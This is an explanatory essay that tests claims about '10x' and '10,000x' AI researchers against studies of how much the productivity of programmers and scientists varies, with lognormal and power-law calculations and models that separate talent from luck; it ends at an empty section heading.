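# 10x and 10,000x AI researchers: how far researchers differ in productivity, and what that means for AI progress

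## What the claim says and how to make it testable

In the software industry, a "10x engineer" is a programmer who supposedly does the work of ten. Since about 2023, people who run AI companies have used much larger figures, up to "10,000x", for the scientists and engineers who develop large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. How much these researchers differ matters for hiring, pay and forecasts of AI. If a few people produce most of the advances, then running many copies of software that could do their work might greatly speed up the field.

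People who quote an "Nx" figure seldom say what they are dividing by, and nobody can check the ratio without knowing that.

### From ten times to ten thousand

Frederick Brooks made an early version of the claim in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on managing software projects. He wrote, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The “10x engineer”*, that the ratios "between best and worst performances" averaged about 10 to 1. He took this from a 1968 study of professional programmers. According to Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, the worst programmer in that study took about 20 times as long as the best to do the initial coding. Both figures compare the best with the worst, but over the years people came to compare the best with the average instead, and kept the figure of ten.

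The number then grew. Reed Hastings of Netflix wrote in 2020 that the best programmer adds more like 100 times the value, in a passage that Slashdot's *Netflix CEO on Paying Sky-High Salaries* reproduces. He also repeated a line often attributed to Bill Gates, that a great writer of software is worth 10,000 times the price of an average one, though he qualified it with "purportedly". The 10,000 figure was therefore a claim about price, and it was circulating before anyone applied it to AI.

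Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea into AI in late 2023 when he posted online: "sure 10x engineers are cool but damn those 10,000x engineer/researchers..." In its May 2025 article *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, Reuters took this to mean that the best AI researchers are 10,000 times as effective as the average. That is a natural reading, but "effective" and "average" are Reuters' words. Altman named no comparison group or measure, and the tone of his post suggests that he hadn't calculated anything.

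Altman was more specific in an August 2025 interview with CNBC, which Ma reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (2025). He said companies were paying so much in the hope that a few algorithmic ideas remained on the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could figure them out. But he also thought the pool of capable people was much bigger than the industry assumed. He said companies could probably find "many thousands" of them, and that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide could do this kind of work.

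A newer version of the claim is about AI tools. In March 2026 LeadDev, a publication for software managers, quoted Venkat Venkataramani, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that "there are easily 1,000x engineers now". He meant engineers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs. His ratio compares a person who uses these agents with, presumably, a person who doesn't, so it doesn't measure how much people differ from each other.

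### Compared with whom, in what, and known when

Within a single dataset, the productivity ratio can change severalfold depending on which programmers are compared. In Joel on Software's *Hitting the High Notes* (2005), an essay on hiring programmers, the fastest students on a university course finished their assignments three or four times faster than the average student and as much as ten times faster than the slowest. The same students could therefore be called "3x" or "10x" programmers. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives a ratio of 3.7 between the programmer at the 90th percentile and the one at the 50th, and notes that other cut-offs give different values.

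The median researcher in a stated group is a better baseline than the slowest researcher or the average. One very slow participant can make the ratio as high as you like, while a few extremely productive ones can pull up the average and shrink the ratio. The group has to be stated because nearly everyone at a leading AI company is a 10,000x researcher compared with the median adult, who does no AI research. Saying that someone is 10,000 times as productive as the median researcher at the same company is a much bolder claim.

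The size of the gap also depends on what is counted. Alan Eustace, then a vice president at Google, said that one top engineer is worth at least 300 times as much as an average one. In *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?*, Mark Guzdial, a professor of computing, points out that Eustace meant value to the company, not the amount of useful code written. Money value depends on how many customers the work reaches as well as how good it is. If two equally skilled engineers each improve a product by 1%, but one product earns $10 billion a year and the other earns $1 million, the first engineer adds 10,000 times as much money. Money value, output (ideas, working programs, papers) and the speed at which a company's research advances are three different quantities.

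The claim should also specify whether the best researchers could have been identified beforehand. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, distinguish performance measured after the fact from performance that can be predicted. Measured differences are often enormous, while predictable differences are smaller and harder to establish, although past citations do predict future ones in science. Employers mostly have less evidence to use. There is no "10x badge", as *I believe in the 10x engineer, but* (2016) puts it, and an engineer who excelled at one company can be ordinary at the next because its focus or technology does not suit them.

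This distinction reconciles Altman's two statements from August 2025, which otherwise look contradictory. Suppose 100,000 equally able people are searching for ten ideas, and chance alone decides who finds each one. In advance, they all have the same prospects. Afterwards, ten people have an idea each and the rest have none. The average is one ten-thousandth of an idea per person, so each finder has produced 10,000 times the average, without any difference in ability. Research is not a pure lottery, but the example shows that a "medium-sized handful" of people can make the discoveries even when a very large number could have made them. It also shows that a company cannot work out whom to hire from a ratio calculated after the fact.

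### Three claims that travel together

People who say that AI has 10,000x researchers are usually making three claims: that researchers differ widely in productivity, that these differences speed up AI progress, and that making software copies of the best researchers would speed it up far more. Each claim needs its own evidence.

An AI model's capabilities depend largely on training compute, the computing power used in its main training run, and on how efficiently the company's methods use that power. Algorithmic progress is improvement in those methods, so that the same capability takes less computing power. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a company that doubles both has four times the effective compute.

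A company can buy training compute, but its researchers work mainly on algorithmic efficiency. That work requires research labour, meaning the time and skill of its staff, and experiment compute, the computing power it uses for research experiments rather than for its main training runs or its customers. The skill includes writing code and research taste, which means choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The natural measure of what better researchers add is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with them than without them. If they let a company make a year's progress in six months, the multiplier is 2.

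A large spread in output need not produce a large multiplier. A researcher who has ten times as many good ideas as the median colleague may have to test them on the same limited supply of chips. A small spread can also produce a large multiplier. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher gets insights from two, a ratio of only 1.5. That small edge is worth a lot because hiring more of the very good researchers does not help much when they all arrive at the same two insights.

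According to the same essay by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, if top researchers earn 100 times as much as others because they are 100 times better, software copies of them could speed up progress much more than copies of an average researcher. The gain could be far smaller if the pay gap comes mostly from the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. Epoch AI also doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems, rest much of their case on this point. Copies might also duplicate each other's insights. If, as in the example of the ten experiments, very good researchers all arrive at the same two insights, a thousand identical copies of the star might all arrive at the same three.

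### What shape the spread has

How surprising a 10,000-fold difference between researchers would be depends on how productivity is distributed. In a bell curve, people cluster symmetrically around the average and extreme cases are very rare, as with adult height. If productivity followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15% of the average, the best person in 1,000 would be only about 1.5 times as productive as the median person.

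A lognormal distribution is a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It arises when many factors multiply. Research plausibly works that way, since good code is wasted on a badly chosen problem, and a well-designed experiment is wasted if the researcher misreads the result. Someone who is 26% better than the median researcher at each of ten such steps would be ten times as productive, because 1.26 to the tenth power is about 10. A 10x researcher therefore doesn't have to be exceptional at any single step. To be 10,000 times as productive, a researcher would have to be about 2.5 times as good as the median at all ten.

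The top end of a power law thins out more slowly still, so a few people can account for a large share of the total output. In a simple version, multiplying the output level by ten divides the number of people who reach it by ten. Of 1,000 people, about 100 produce at least 10 times as much as the least productive person, ten produce at least 100 times as much, and one produces at least 1,000 times as much. That top person is still only about 500 times as productive as the median.

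Daniel and Todd call distributions such as the lognormal and the power law heavy-tailed. They found that this label covers very different cases, in which the top 1% of people accounted for anywhere from 4% to more than 80% of the total, depending on the field and the measure. They also warn that one can rarely tell from the data which of the two shapes is right, and that extrapolating beyond the observed range is risky, which applies with some force to a figure like 10,000.

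If productivity is lognormally distributed, any one measure of its spread determines all the others. Someone whose log productivity is *z* standard deviations above the median produces e^(*σz*) times the median, where *σ* is the standard deviation of log productivity. The value of *z* is about 1.28 at the 90th percentile and 3.09 for the best person in 1,000. The table starts from the 90–10 ratio, which is the productivity of someone at the 90th percentile divided by that of someone at the 10th.

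| 90–10 ratio | 90th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Best in 1,000, as a multiple of the median | Share of output from the less productive half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 16 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 260 | 4% |
| 2,100 | 46 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The ratio of 3.7 between the programmer at the 90th percentile and the median one is slightly larger than the 3.2 in the table. On a lognormal curve, it would put the best programmer in 1,000 at about 23 times the median. For the best programmer in 1,000 to reach 10,000 times the median on such a curve, a programmer at the 90th percentile would have to do the work of 46 median colleagues, a difference that a company ought to notice without any statistics.

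### A laboratory of 1,000 people

A simpler check needs no assumption about curves. Suppose one person in a laboratory of 1,000 produces 10,000 times as much as each of the other 999. If each of the others produces one unit a year, the laboratory produces 10,999 units a year, and that person produces 10,000 of them, or 91%. Without that person, the others would need about eleven years to produce what the laboratory now produces in one.

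The figure is still hard to defend if a leading company has several such people. Reuters heard estimates of between a few dozen and around a thousand people in the whole elite. If ten of them worked in the laboratory, losing one would reduce output by only about 10%. But the ten would produce 99% of the output and the other 990 people 1%, which makes it hard to explain why the company employs those 990, at salaries that Epoch AI puts at around a million dollars a year for most researchers at the leading companies. Assuming that the other staff differ among themselves does not help much either, because half the staff would still contribute almost nothing (last row of the table).

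The better reply is that the ten could do nothing without the systems that the other 990 build and run. This is probably true, but it also means the claim can't be literally true, because joint work doesn't give each person a separate output from which to calculate a ratio.

So the 10,000x figure doesn't hold for how much work a researcher does compared with typical colleagues at the same company, or for how much one person speeds up the company. It can still hold for how much money the work earns. A small improvement to a product with a billion users may well be worth 10,000 times what the same improvement would earn elsewhere, and a company in a close race may pay accordingly.

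The claim can also hold, in a way, for rare ideas. *I believe in the 10x engineer, but* allows for people who build something that an average engineer could not have built in any amount of time, and for them the ratio could be 1,000 or infinity. Counting ordinary output can't test this, but one can ask how much later somebody else would have had the idea. If Altman is right that many thousands of people are capable of this work, the delay might often be short, at least where those people also have the computing power to test their ideas.

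## Counting output: papers, citations and code

Researchers have collected counts of ordinary output since 1926. These counts can be used to test most versions of the claim, though not to determine how rare the best ideas are. Among scientists and programmers, the spread in output is much wider than a bell curve allows, but much narrower than 10,000 to 1. Even for similar people, the measured spread depends on whether researchers count whole papers, shares of papers, citations or finished programs.

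### Papers per scientist

In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, Lotka (1926) counted the entries under each surname beginning with A or B in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916. He credited joint papers only to the senior author. Of the 6,891 chemists, 57.9% had one paper, 15.4% had two and 7.2% had three. He did the same for 1,325 physicists in a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900, and 59.2% of them appeared once.

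In both lists, the number of people with *n* papers was roughly the number with one paper divided by *n*². This is Lotka's inverse-square law, and it implies that about 61% of authors have only one paper. If a share C has one paper, then C/4 has two, C/9 has three and so on. These shares must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so C is 6/π². When Lotka estimated the exponent from the data rather than assuming 2, he got 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, objected that later investigators had wrongly extended the law to other fields.

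Lotka did not calculate the top 1%'s share of output, but his table contains enough data to do so. The 69 most prolific chemists wrote about 16% of the 22,939 chemistry papers, nearly as many as the 3,991 chemists who wrote one paper each. The median chemist wrote one paper, and the chemist at the one-in-1,000 mark wrote 80. The physicists' list covered only outstanding work, and the top 1% had about 11% of its entries. It was therefore, if anything, less concentrated than the chemists' list of all work, although it leaves out the many physicists who never did anything outstanding.

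If the inverse-square law held all the way up, 10,000x researchers would be fairly common. The share of authors with at least *n* papers would be about 0.61/*n*, so about one author in 16,000 would have at least 10,000 papers. Reaching that total in ten years would take nearly three papers a day, which nobody manages, and the law fails in Lotka's own table at much lower counts. It implies that about 37 of the chemists would have 115 papers or more, but only one did. The table has 71 chemists with more than 30 papers, where the law implies about 137, although Lotka thought there were somewhat more very productive people than his law predicts.

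The one exception was a chemist named Abderhalden, who had 346 papers, or one every ten or eleven days. Lotka suggested considering such figures separately, "since they are not the product of one person unassisted".

### Shockley's multiplied skills

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others in the same laboratories. According to *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019), the fastest published up to about 100 times as fast as the slowest, and publication rates followed a lognormal distribution.

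Shockley's explanation was that modest advantages in several skills multiply, as in the previous section's example of ten steps. In the version by Sornette and his co-authors, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of ten sub-tasks is about 58 times as productive.

How much researchers differ depends heavily on whether the same people tend to have all the skills. Suppose that a researcher one standard deviation above the median at a given step is 50% better at it. If the ten skills are unrelated, hardly anyone is that good at all of them, and only about one researcher in 1,300 is at least 58 times as productive as the median. If every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5, the best researcher in 1,000 is roughly 10,000 times as productive as the median. This is probably the best theoretical case for the 10,000x figure, since people who are good at one intellectual task tend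 to be good at others.

But Shockley's data don't fit the correlated version of the model, which would give a 90–10 ratio of more than 2,000. In a laboratory of 100 people with lognormal output, a 50- to 100-fold gap between the best and the worst corresponds to a 90–10 ratio of only about 7 to 11. Either the skills were more independent than the correlated version assumes, or people differed by much less than 50% at each step.

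### Converting one measure of spread into another

Studies report the spread in different ways, so comparing them requires converting their figures. The previous section's lognormal formula, e^(*σz*), gives *σ* as the natural logarithm of someone's ratio to the median, divided by *z*. The 90th and 10th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations above and below the median, so the 90–10 ratio is e^(2.56*σ*).

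If the best researcher in 1,000 is 10,000 times as productive as the median, the 90–10 ratio is about 2,100, as the earlier table showed. The claim is easier to defend if it concerns one researcher in a million. Then *z* is 4.75, *σ* is 1.94 and the 90–10 ratio is about 140, which is still a very large difference between two fairly ordinary colleagues. But there may be no one-in-a-million researcher if the comparison group is only the few hundred thousand people Altman thinks could do this kind of work.

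Two more conversions help with the studies below. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *x* standard deviations above its middle. In a lognormal distribution, the share of people who produce less than the average is Φ(*σ*/2), and the top 1% of people produce Φ(*σ* − 2.33) of the output.

The reliability of these results depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The estimate of 23 times the median for the best programmer in 1,000 started from the 90th percentile in *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes*. Extrapolating instead from the ratio between the 75th and 25th percentiles in the same data, which is 2.55, gives about 9 times the median. An estimate for the top person in 1,000 can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and one for the top person in a million by more.

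### Programmers and the 28-to-1 ratio

Brooks's ratio of 10 to 1 comes from a 1968 study designed to compare two ways of debugging rather than to compare programmers. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, tested whether programmers fix errors faster when they work directly at a computer terminal or when they hand in a program and wait two hours for the result. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote one program to evaluate equations and another to solve a maze. They debugged one online and the other offline.

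Programmers worked faster online, but people remembered the study for the differences between individuals. The slowest programmer needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The ratio for debugging the maze program was 26 to 1, and the ratios for writing the two programs were 16 to 1 and 25 to 1. Sackman and colleagues drew a lesson about the worst programmers. One poor programmer could use up as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, so employers could save a lot by weeding them out.

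Lampson (1967) had already criticised an earlier report of the experiment for failing to consider what its numbers meant. In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey pointed out that the 28-to-1 ratio compared a programmer who took 170 hours working offline in machine language with one who took 6 hours working online in a high-level language. Dickey attributed only a 5-to-1 range to the programmers themselves.

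*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) found a ratio of 14 to 1 after separating the online and offline groups, and 9.5 to 1 after also leaving out people who used machine language. *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (Jørgensen) compared only programmers who did the same task in the same environment, which left groups of four or five, and found an average of 4 to 1. All these figures come from the same twelve programmers.

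Prechelt proposed comparing the typical person in the slowest quarter with the typical person in the fastest quarter, to avoid the weakness of best-to-worst ratios. He gathered working times for 614 people on 61 tasks and found that the slower of the two usually took 2 to 3 times as long. The same comparison between the slower and faster halves gave a ratio of about 2. Gaps of more than 10 to 1 between individuals were rare except when people had to write a program from scratch.

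Most of Prechelt's groups were computer science students. He thought working programmers, whose training varies more, might differ more than this. Some people in his data saved time by handing in worse work.

Jørgensen dealt with the second problem by using experiments in which programmers had to keep working until their solutions were good enough. Across 21 tasks, the standard deviation of productivity averaged 55% of the mean, and the more productive half of the programmers was 2.44 times as productive as the other half. On a lognormal curve, one of the two shapes that fitted best, this spread gives a *σ* of 0.51 and a 90–10 ratio of 3.7. The best programmer in 1,000 would be 5 times as productive as the median. About one in 270,000 would be at least 10 times as productive, if the curve holds that far out.

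In a Carnegie Mellon University study, 494 people, most of them professionals, wrote the same ten programs in C, according to Nexus Decode's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020). Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball* reports that the study's author concluded that differences between programmers were often explained by a few very slow people and large day-to-day swings in each person's speed.

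Believers in the 10x programmer can fairly object that these experiments give exceptional programmers little chance to stand out, because everyone gets the same well-defined task and nearly everyone can finish it. Jørgensen cites a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one application at one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, so its average member completed ten times as many as the average member of the rest. One person completed 8.3% of all the tasks.

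If those counts were lognormal, the 90–10 ratio would be about 37, ten times the ratio in the experiments. Some of the difference is spurious, because people who worked on the application part time, or for only a few months, would have completed fewer tasks even if they were just as productive. But that probably doesn't explain all of it. Jørgensen also mentions a developer who finished a web project in less than a week, with good results, when others took weeks or months on the same project.

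### Large samples of researchers

In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis assembled a much larger collection: 198 groups containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They tested whether performance in each group was closer to a bell curve or a power law. It was closer to a power law in 186 of the groups, according to WGBH's *Put Away the Bell Curve* (2014).

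Most of the people in the collection were researchers. These 490,185 researchers, in 54 fields, published 943,224 papers between January 2000 and June 2009. The power law fitted their output better than the bell curve in every field. On the measure of misfit that O'Boyle and Aguinis used, the power law averaged 23,888 and the bell curve averaged 44 trillion.

A margin like that is strong evidence against the bell curve but much weaker evidence for the power law, because the test compared only those two and a lognormal curve might have fit better than either. As Jørgensen notes, Aguinis and other colleagues argued in 2017 that several shapes, including the lognormal, were likely to cover most data on productivity. Which curve is right matters a great deal for the 10,000x claim. On Lotka's power law, one author in 16,000 would reach 10,000 times the median, while on a lognormal curve with the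 same concentration as his chemists, fewer than one in a billion would.

The sample is also a problem. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted papers in the five leading journals of each field and included only people who had published at least one. Such a cut-off produces a skewed distribution by itself. Men's heights follow a bell curve, but among men taller than 1.95 metres, most are only just above that height and a few are much taller. Output among researchers who publish in leading journals could look just as skewed even if ability and output in the whole profession were not.

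Construx, a consultancy that defends the 10x claim, correctly points out that counts tend to leave out people who produce nothing, and so understate the variation. But including those people makes the ratio less useful. If more than half of a group has published nothing, the median is zero, and anyone with one paper counts as infinitely more productive than the median researcher.

Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova (2017), in *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity*, avoided the cut-off by starting with people instead of papers. Italy officially assigns every professor to one field, so the researchers could include those who had published nothing. Their data covered 31,532 professors in 180 fields and 230,731 publications from 2009 to 2013.

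They also measured output more carefully. Each paper's score is its number of citations divided by the average for cited Italian papers from the same year and subject, and its authors share that score. In most fields they share it equally, so a paper with four authors and twice the average number of citations adds 2 × 1/4, or 0.5, to each author's total. A professor's productivity is their total divided by the number of years.

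Output was skewed in these fields too, but the degree of skew varied widely between them. Abramo and colleagues' most detailed breakdown is for chemistry, where on average 67.7% of professors were below the mean for their field. On a lognormal curve, this corresponds to a *σ* of 0.92 and a 90–10 ratio of about 11. Under a power law, the top of the distribution would have the same shape as the whole, but only three of the eleven chemistry fields came close to that.

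The same conversion gives a 90–10 ratio of about 32 for Lotka's chemists. The Italian figure is lower partly because it covers only employed professors, while Lotka's index included anyone who had ever sent in a paper. Sharing credit among co-authors probably lowers the Italian figure too, since the longest publication lists often belong to people who run large groups.

### Elastic papers and popular papers

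Paper counts depend partly on how researchers divide up their results. If two researchers have identical results and one publishes them as a single paper while the other publishes five, the second will look five times as productive. Co-authorship inflates the counts further, because each author counts the whole paper. *Productivity of a Scientist*, which covers 53 million authors and close to 90 million papers, reports that the number of papers per scientist has fallen over the past century, while the number with each scientist's name on them has stayed fairly stable. The two trends differ because papers now have more authors.

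Counting citations corrects for trivial papers but introduces another distortion, because scientists find papers through other papers' references, so a paper that already has many citations gets more. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, built a model in which all scientists are equally able and the more citations a paper has, the less likely it is to stop collecting them.

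In one version of Klebanov and Kuvaeva's model, an uncited paper has a 1 in 2 chance of never getting a citation, while a paper with 98 citations has only a 1 in 100 chance of never getting another. The share of papers with at least *c* citations is then 1/(*c* + 1). About one paper in 10,000 collects at least 10,000 citations and half collect none, even though all researchers in the model are equally able. Popularity could therefore produce such a spread without any difference in ability, but that possibility doesn't justify Klebanov and Kuvaeva's conclusion that citation counts are meaningless as a measure of scientific value. The next section discusses how much of the real spread popularity does produce.

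Book markets work similarly. In Daniel and Todd's review of performance in many occupations, the top 1% of authors on the *New York Times* bestseller list stayed there more than 25 times as long as the median author on the list, though few readers would say they wrote 25 times as well.

### What a 10,000x researcher would look like in the counts

The table below puts the main counts on the same scale. It assumes that each count follows a lognormal curve, so the figures for the best person in 1,000 are rough. For Lotka's chemists, for instance, the curve gives 64, but the actual figure was 80.

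| Group and unit | 90–10 ratio | Best in 1,000, as a multiple of the median | Share of output from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, speed on the same task (Jørgensen) | 3.7 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Italian chemistry professors, shared papers weighted by citations (Abramo and colleagues) | 11 | 17 | 8% |
| Chemists in 1907–1916, whole papers (Lotka) | 32 | 64 | 16% |
| Programmers at one company, completed tasks (cited by Jørgensen) | 37 | 79 | 18% |
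| Hypothetical: one in a million is 10,000x | 140 | 400 | 35% |
| Hypothetical: one in 1,000 is 10,000x | 2,100 | 10,000 | 74% |

For comparison with the last column, Daniel and Todd's review found that the top 1% of workers in less complex jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, produce 3% to 3.7% of the total output. Programmers who work on set tasks fall within that range. Spreads are wide when people choose their own work, when output accumulates over years and when the count includes how widely others use the result. Researchers at AI companies work under all three conditions, so the experiments with set tasks probably understate how much they differ. But even with the widest real spread in the table, a 10,000x person would be rarer than one in a billion.

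None of these studies covers machine-learning researchers separately. The closest group is the 2,893 professors of mathematics and computer science in Abramo and colleagues' study, few of whom would have worked on anything like today's language models. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted only journal articles, while machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences.

Counting papers per author at the main machine-learning conferences would give a first test. The top 1% of authors would account for about 8% of output if it were as concentrated as among the Italian chemists, and about 16% if it were as concentrated as among Lotka's chemists. To match the 10,000x claim, they would have to account for 35% or 74%, depending on how rare 10,000x researchers are supposed to be.

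The count would be less informative about the leading companies, which keep much of their research secret. Some of their reports on large models also list hundreds of authors. If a report has 500 authors, each gets credit for a whole paper under one counting rule and 1/500 of a paper under another, and neither rule shows who had the idea.

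## Separating ability from luck, position and resources

A researcher's output depends on ability and on which projects happened to work, how much money and equipment the researcher had, and how much attention the results got. When unrelated factors multiply, the variances of their logarithms add, so each factor makes output more unequal than ability alone would. If ability accounts for half the variance in log output, the standard deviation of log ability is 0.71 times that of log output. A 90–10 ratio of 32 in output, like that of Lotka's chemists, would then correspond to a ratio of only about 12 in ability. If abler people also get more resources, which seems likely, the same spread in ability produces an even wider spread in output.

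The hard part is finding out what ability's share really is, since nobody can observe ability directly.

### A stable factor and a random draw

One approach relies on luck changing from paper to paper while ability, presumably, stays much the same. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years. Their model is

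*c*₁₀ = *Q* × *p*

where *c*₁₀ is the number of citations a paper gets in its first ten years, *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist, and *p* is a random draw for each paper, from the same lognormal distribution for everyone. The idea is that scientists pick projects of varying potential, more or less by chance, and then make more or less of them depending on their *Q*.

To estimate *Q*, Sinatra and colleagues average the logarithms of the citation counts of all of a scientist's papers, subtract the average logarithm of *p*, and then undo the logarithm. One hit therefore has little effect on *Q*. If a scientist has 50 equally cited papers and one of them gets 100 times as many citations, the average citation count triples, but *Q* rises by only about 10%.

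The variance of log *Q* was 0.21 and that of log *p* was 0.93, so *Q* accounted for only 18% of the variance in how well a paper did. On a lognormal curve, a physicist at the 90th percentile has 3.2 times the *Q* of one at the 10th, and the best physicist in 1,000 has about four times the median. Luck alone makes a paper at the 90th percentile of a scientist's own work do 12 times as well as one at the 10th.

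*Q* accounts for more of the variance in broader samples. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the model to 28 creative fields, 14 of them sciences. Luck accounted for 51.7% of the variance in theoretical computer science and 55.5% in astronomy. The physicists in the earlier study had all stayed in research for two decades, which probably excluded many people with a low *Q* and narrowed the differences in *Q*.

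These shares matter to an employer who knows a candidate only from one famous paper. Suppose the paper has 100 times the typical number of citations. If *Q* accounts for 18% of the variance, the best guess is that the candidate's *Q* is 2.3 times the median (100^0.18 ≈ 2.3). With the share from theoretical computer science, it is about 9 times the median. In both cases, most of the 100-fold success does little to predict how well the candidate's next paper will do.

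Sinatra and colleagues also found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in their career. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists did publish their most cited paper within 20 years of starting, but changes in how many papers they wrote each year fully explained this. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the timing of the most cited paper followed the same pattern. Papers from before and after it had about the same average number of citations.

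Over a whole career, luck partly averages out. By the variances above, it accounts for 82% of the differences between single papers, but only 15% of the differences between scientists' (logarithmic) averages over 25 papers. Luck matters more for a scientist's best paper. Among scientists with 50 papers each, luck and *Q* contribute about equally to differences in how well their best papers do. A long run of good work is therefore much better evidence of ability than one great discovery. If AI progress depends on a handful of great discoveries, the work that matters most is weaker evidence of the ability of the researchers who did it.

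Luck doesn't explain all of the difference between scientists, though. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write about 100 papers for the best of them to get 30 citations, while the best of 100 papers by a physicist with a *Q* of 10 gets about 250. *Q* also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations did. For 95% of the scientists with at least 50 papers, it changed no more between the first and second half of their papers than would be expected by chance.

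Its forecasts were less exact. Sinatra and colleagues used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) after 40 papers. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of scientists, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model captured everything that matters.

### What else might be in Q

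A stable *Q* may reflect something other than ability, since a scientist who spends a whole career at a famous university also has a stable advantage. Sinatra said in Northeastern University's *New study* that *Q* is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist". She described it as a measure of how the scientific community perceives someone's output, which may depend on institution, location and even gender.

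Janosov and colleagues' data on film directors show how far audience size can distort *Q*. They measured a film's impact by how many IMDb users had rated it. Christopher Nolan has the highest *Q*, at 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca* and died in 1962, has 4.8. Nolan's *Q* is 358 times Curtiz's, which is not a plausible difference in directing ability.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that reputation could produce much the same pattern without any differences in talent. He simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each. The first citations were assigned at random. In each later round, scientists copied citations from the previous round, and were more likely to copy those to authors who already had many citations. In over half the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers after 20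 rounds, which represented ten years. The chance of this would be 0.2% if the top papers were distributed among scientists at random.

Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated the curve for their comparison model, in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The correct curve is much closer to the *Q* model's, but it still fits the data less well.

There is some evidence that scientists copy citations. Simkin and a co-author used misprints that spread from one reference list to the next to estimate that about 80% of citations are copies. Simkin also notes that only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a top award in mathematics, were on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. As Simkin acknowledges, that is still far more than chance would give, because fewer than 1% of mathematicians were on the list. But the 16 winners who were not on it include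 Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Citations evidently reflect both ability and reputation. They can exaggerate differences in ability or, as the case of Wiles suggests, miss very large ones.

*Q* may not be constant either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes a model in which a person's level temporarily rises above its usual value. The finding that a researcher's best paper can come at any point in a career doesn't rule this out, because a streak could also start at any point. An employer who hires based on recent work might therefore get the rest of a streak, or might hire someone just as it ends.

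### Simulations in which luck wins

In *Talent vs Luck*, Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) argued that the most successful people are almost never the most talented. They simulated 1,000 people over 40-year careers. Talent follows a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and everyone starts with 10 units of success. Lucky and unlucky events move around at random. An unlucky event halves the success of anyone it reaches, while a lucky event doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

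In a typical run, the most successful person ended with 2,560 units of success and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit. The top 20 people held 44% of all the success. A bell curve of talent can therefore lead to extremely unequal results, so a power law in output does not prove a power law in ability.

The simulation's rules give talent almost no effect, so its results don't show that luck dominates real careers. People met an average of 1.35 lucky events in 40 years. Someone with a talent of 0.9 turns about 1.2 of these into doublings of their success, and someone with a talent of 0.6 about 0.8. That difference of 0.4 doublings makes the more talented person only about 1.3 times as successful, while the luckiest person in the run gained eight doublings. About 680 people have a talent between 0.5 and 0.7 and only one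 or two are above 0.9, so the luckiest person will nearly always be someone of ordinary talent.

In the simulation, talent doesn't help people find opportunities, avoid setbacks or get more out of a good idea. If the person with a talent of 0.9 also found three times as many opportunities, their advantage would grow from 1.3 times to about 7 times. Sornette and colleagues object to the use of a bell curve for talent. If merit is lognormal, as Shockley's model of multiplied skills implies, a bell curve makes luck look more important than it is. With a wide enough lognormal distribution, merit alone could explain all the inequality.

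The same problem affects the advice that Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) drew from the model in *Exploring the role of talent and luck in getting success*. They found that dividing research money equally helped about 15 times as many talented people as giving it to the most successful 10%. However, they counted talented people as helped if they ended with more than their initial 10 units. Equal division gives everyone another 10 units every five years, so it was almost certain to do well on this measure.

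### Near misses and narrow wins

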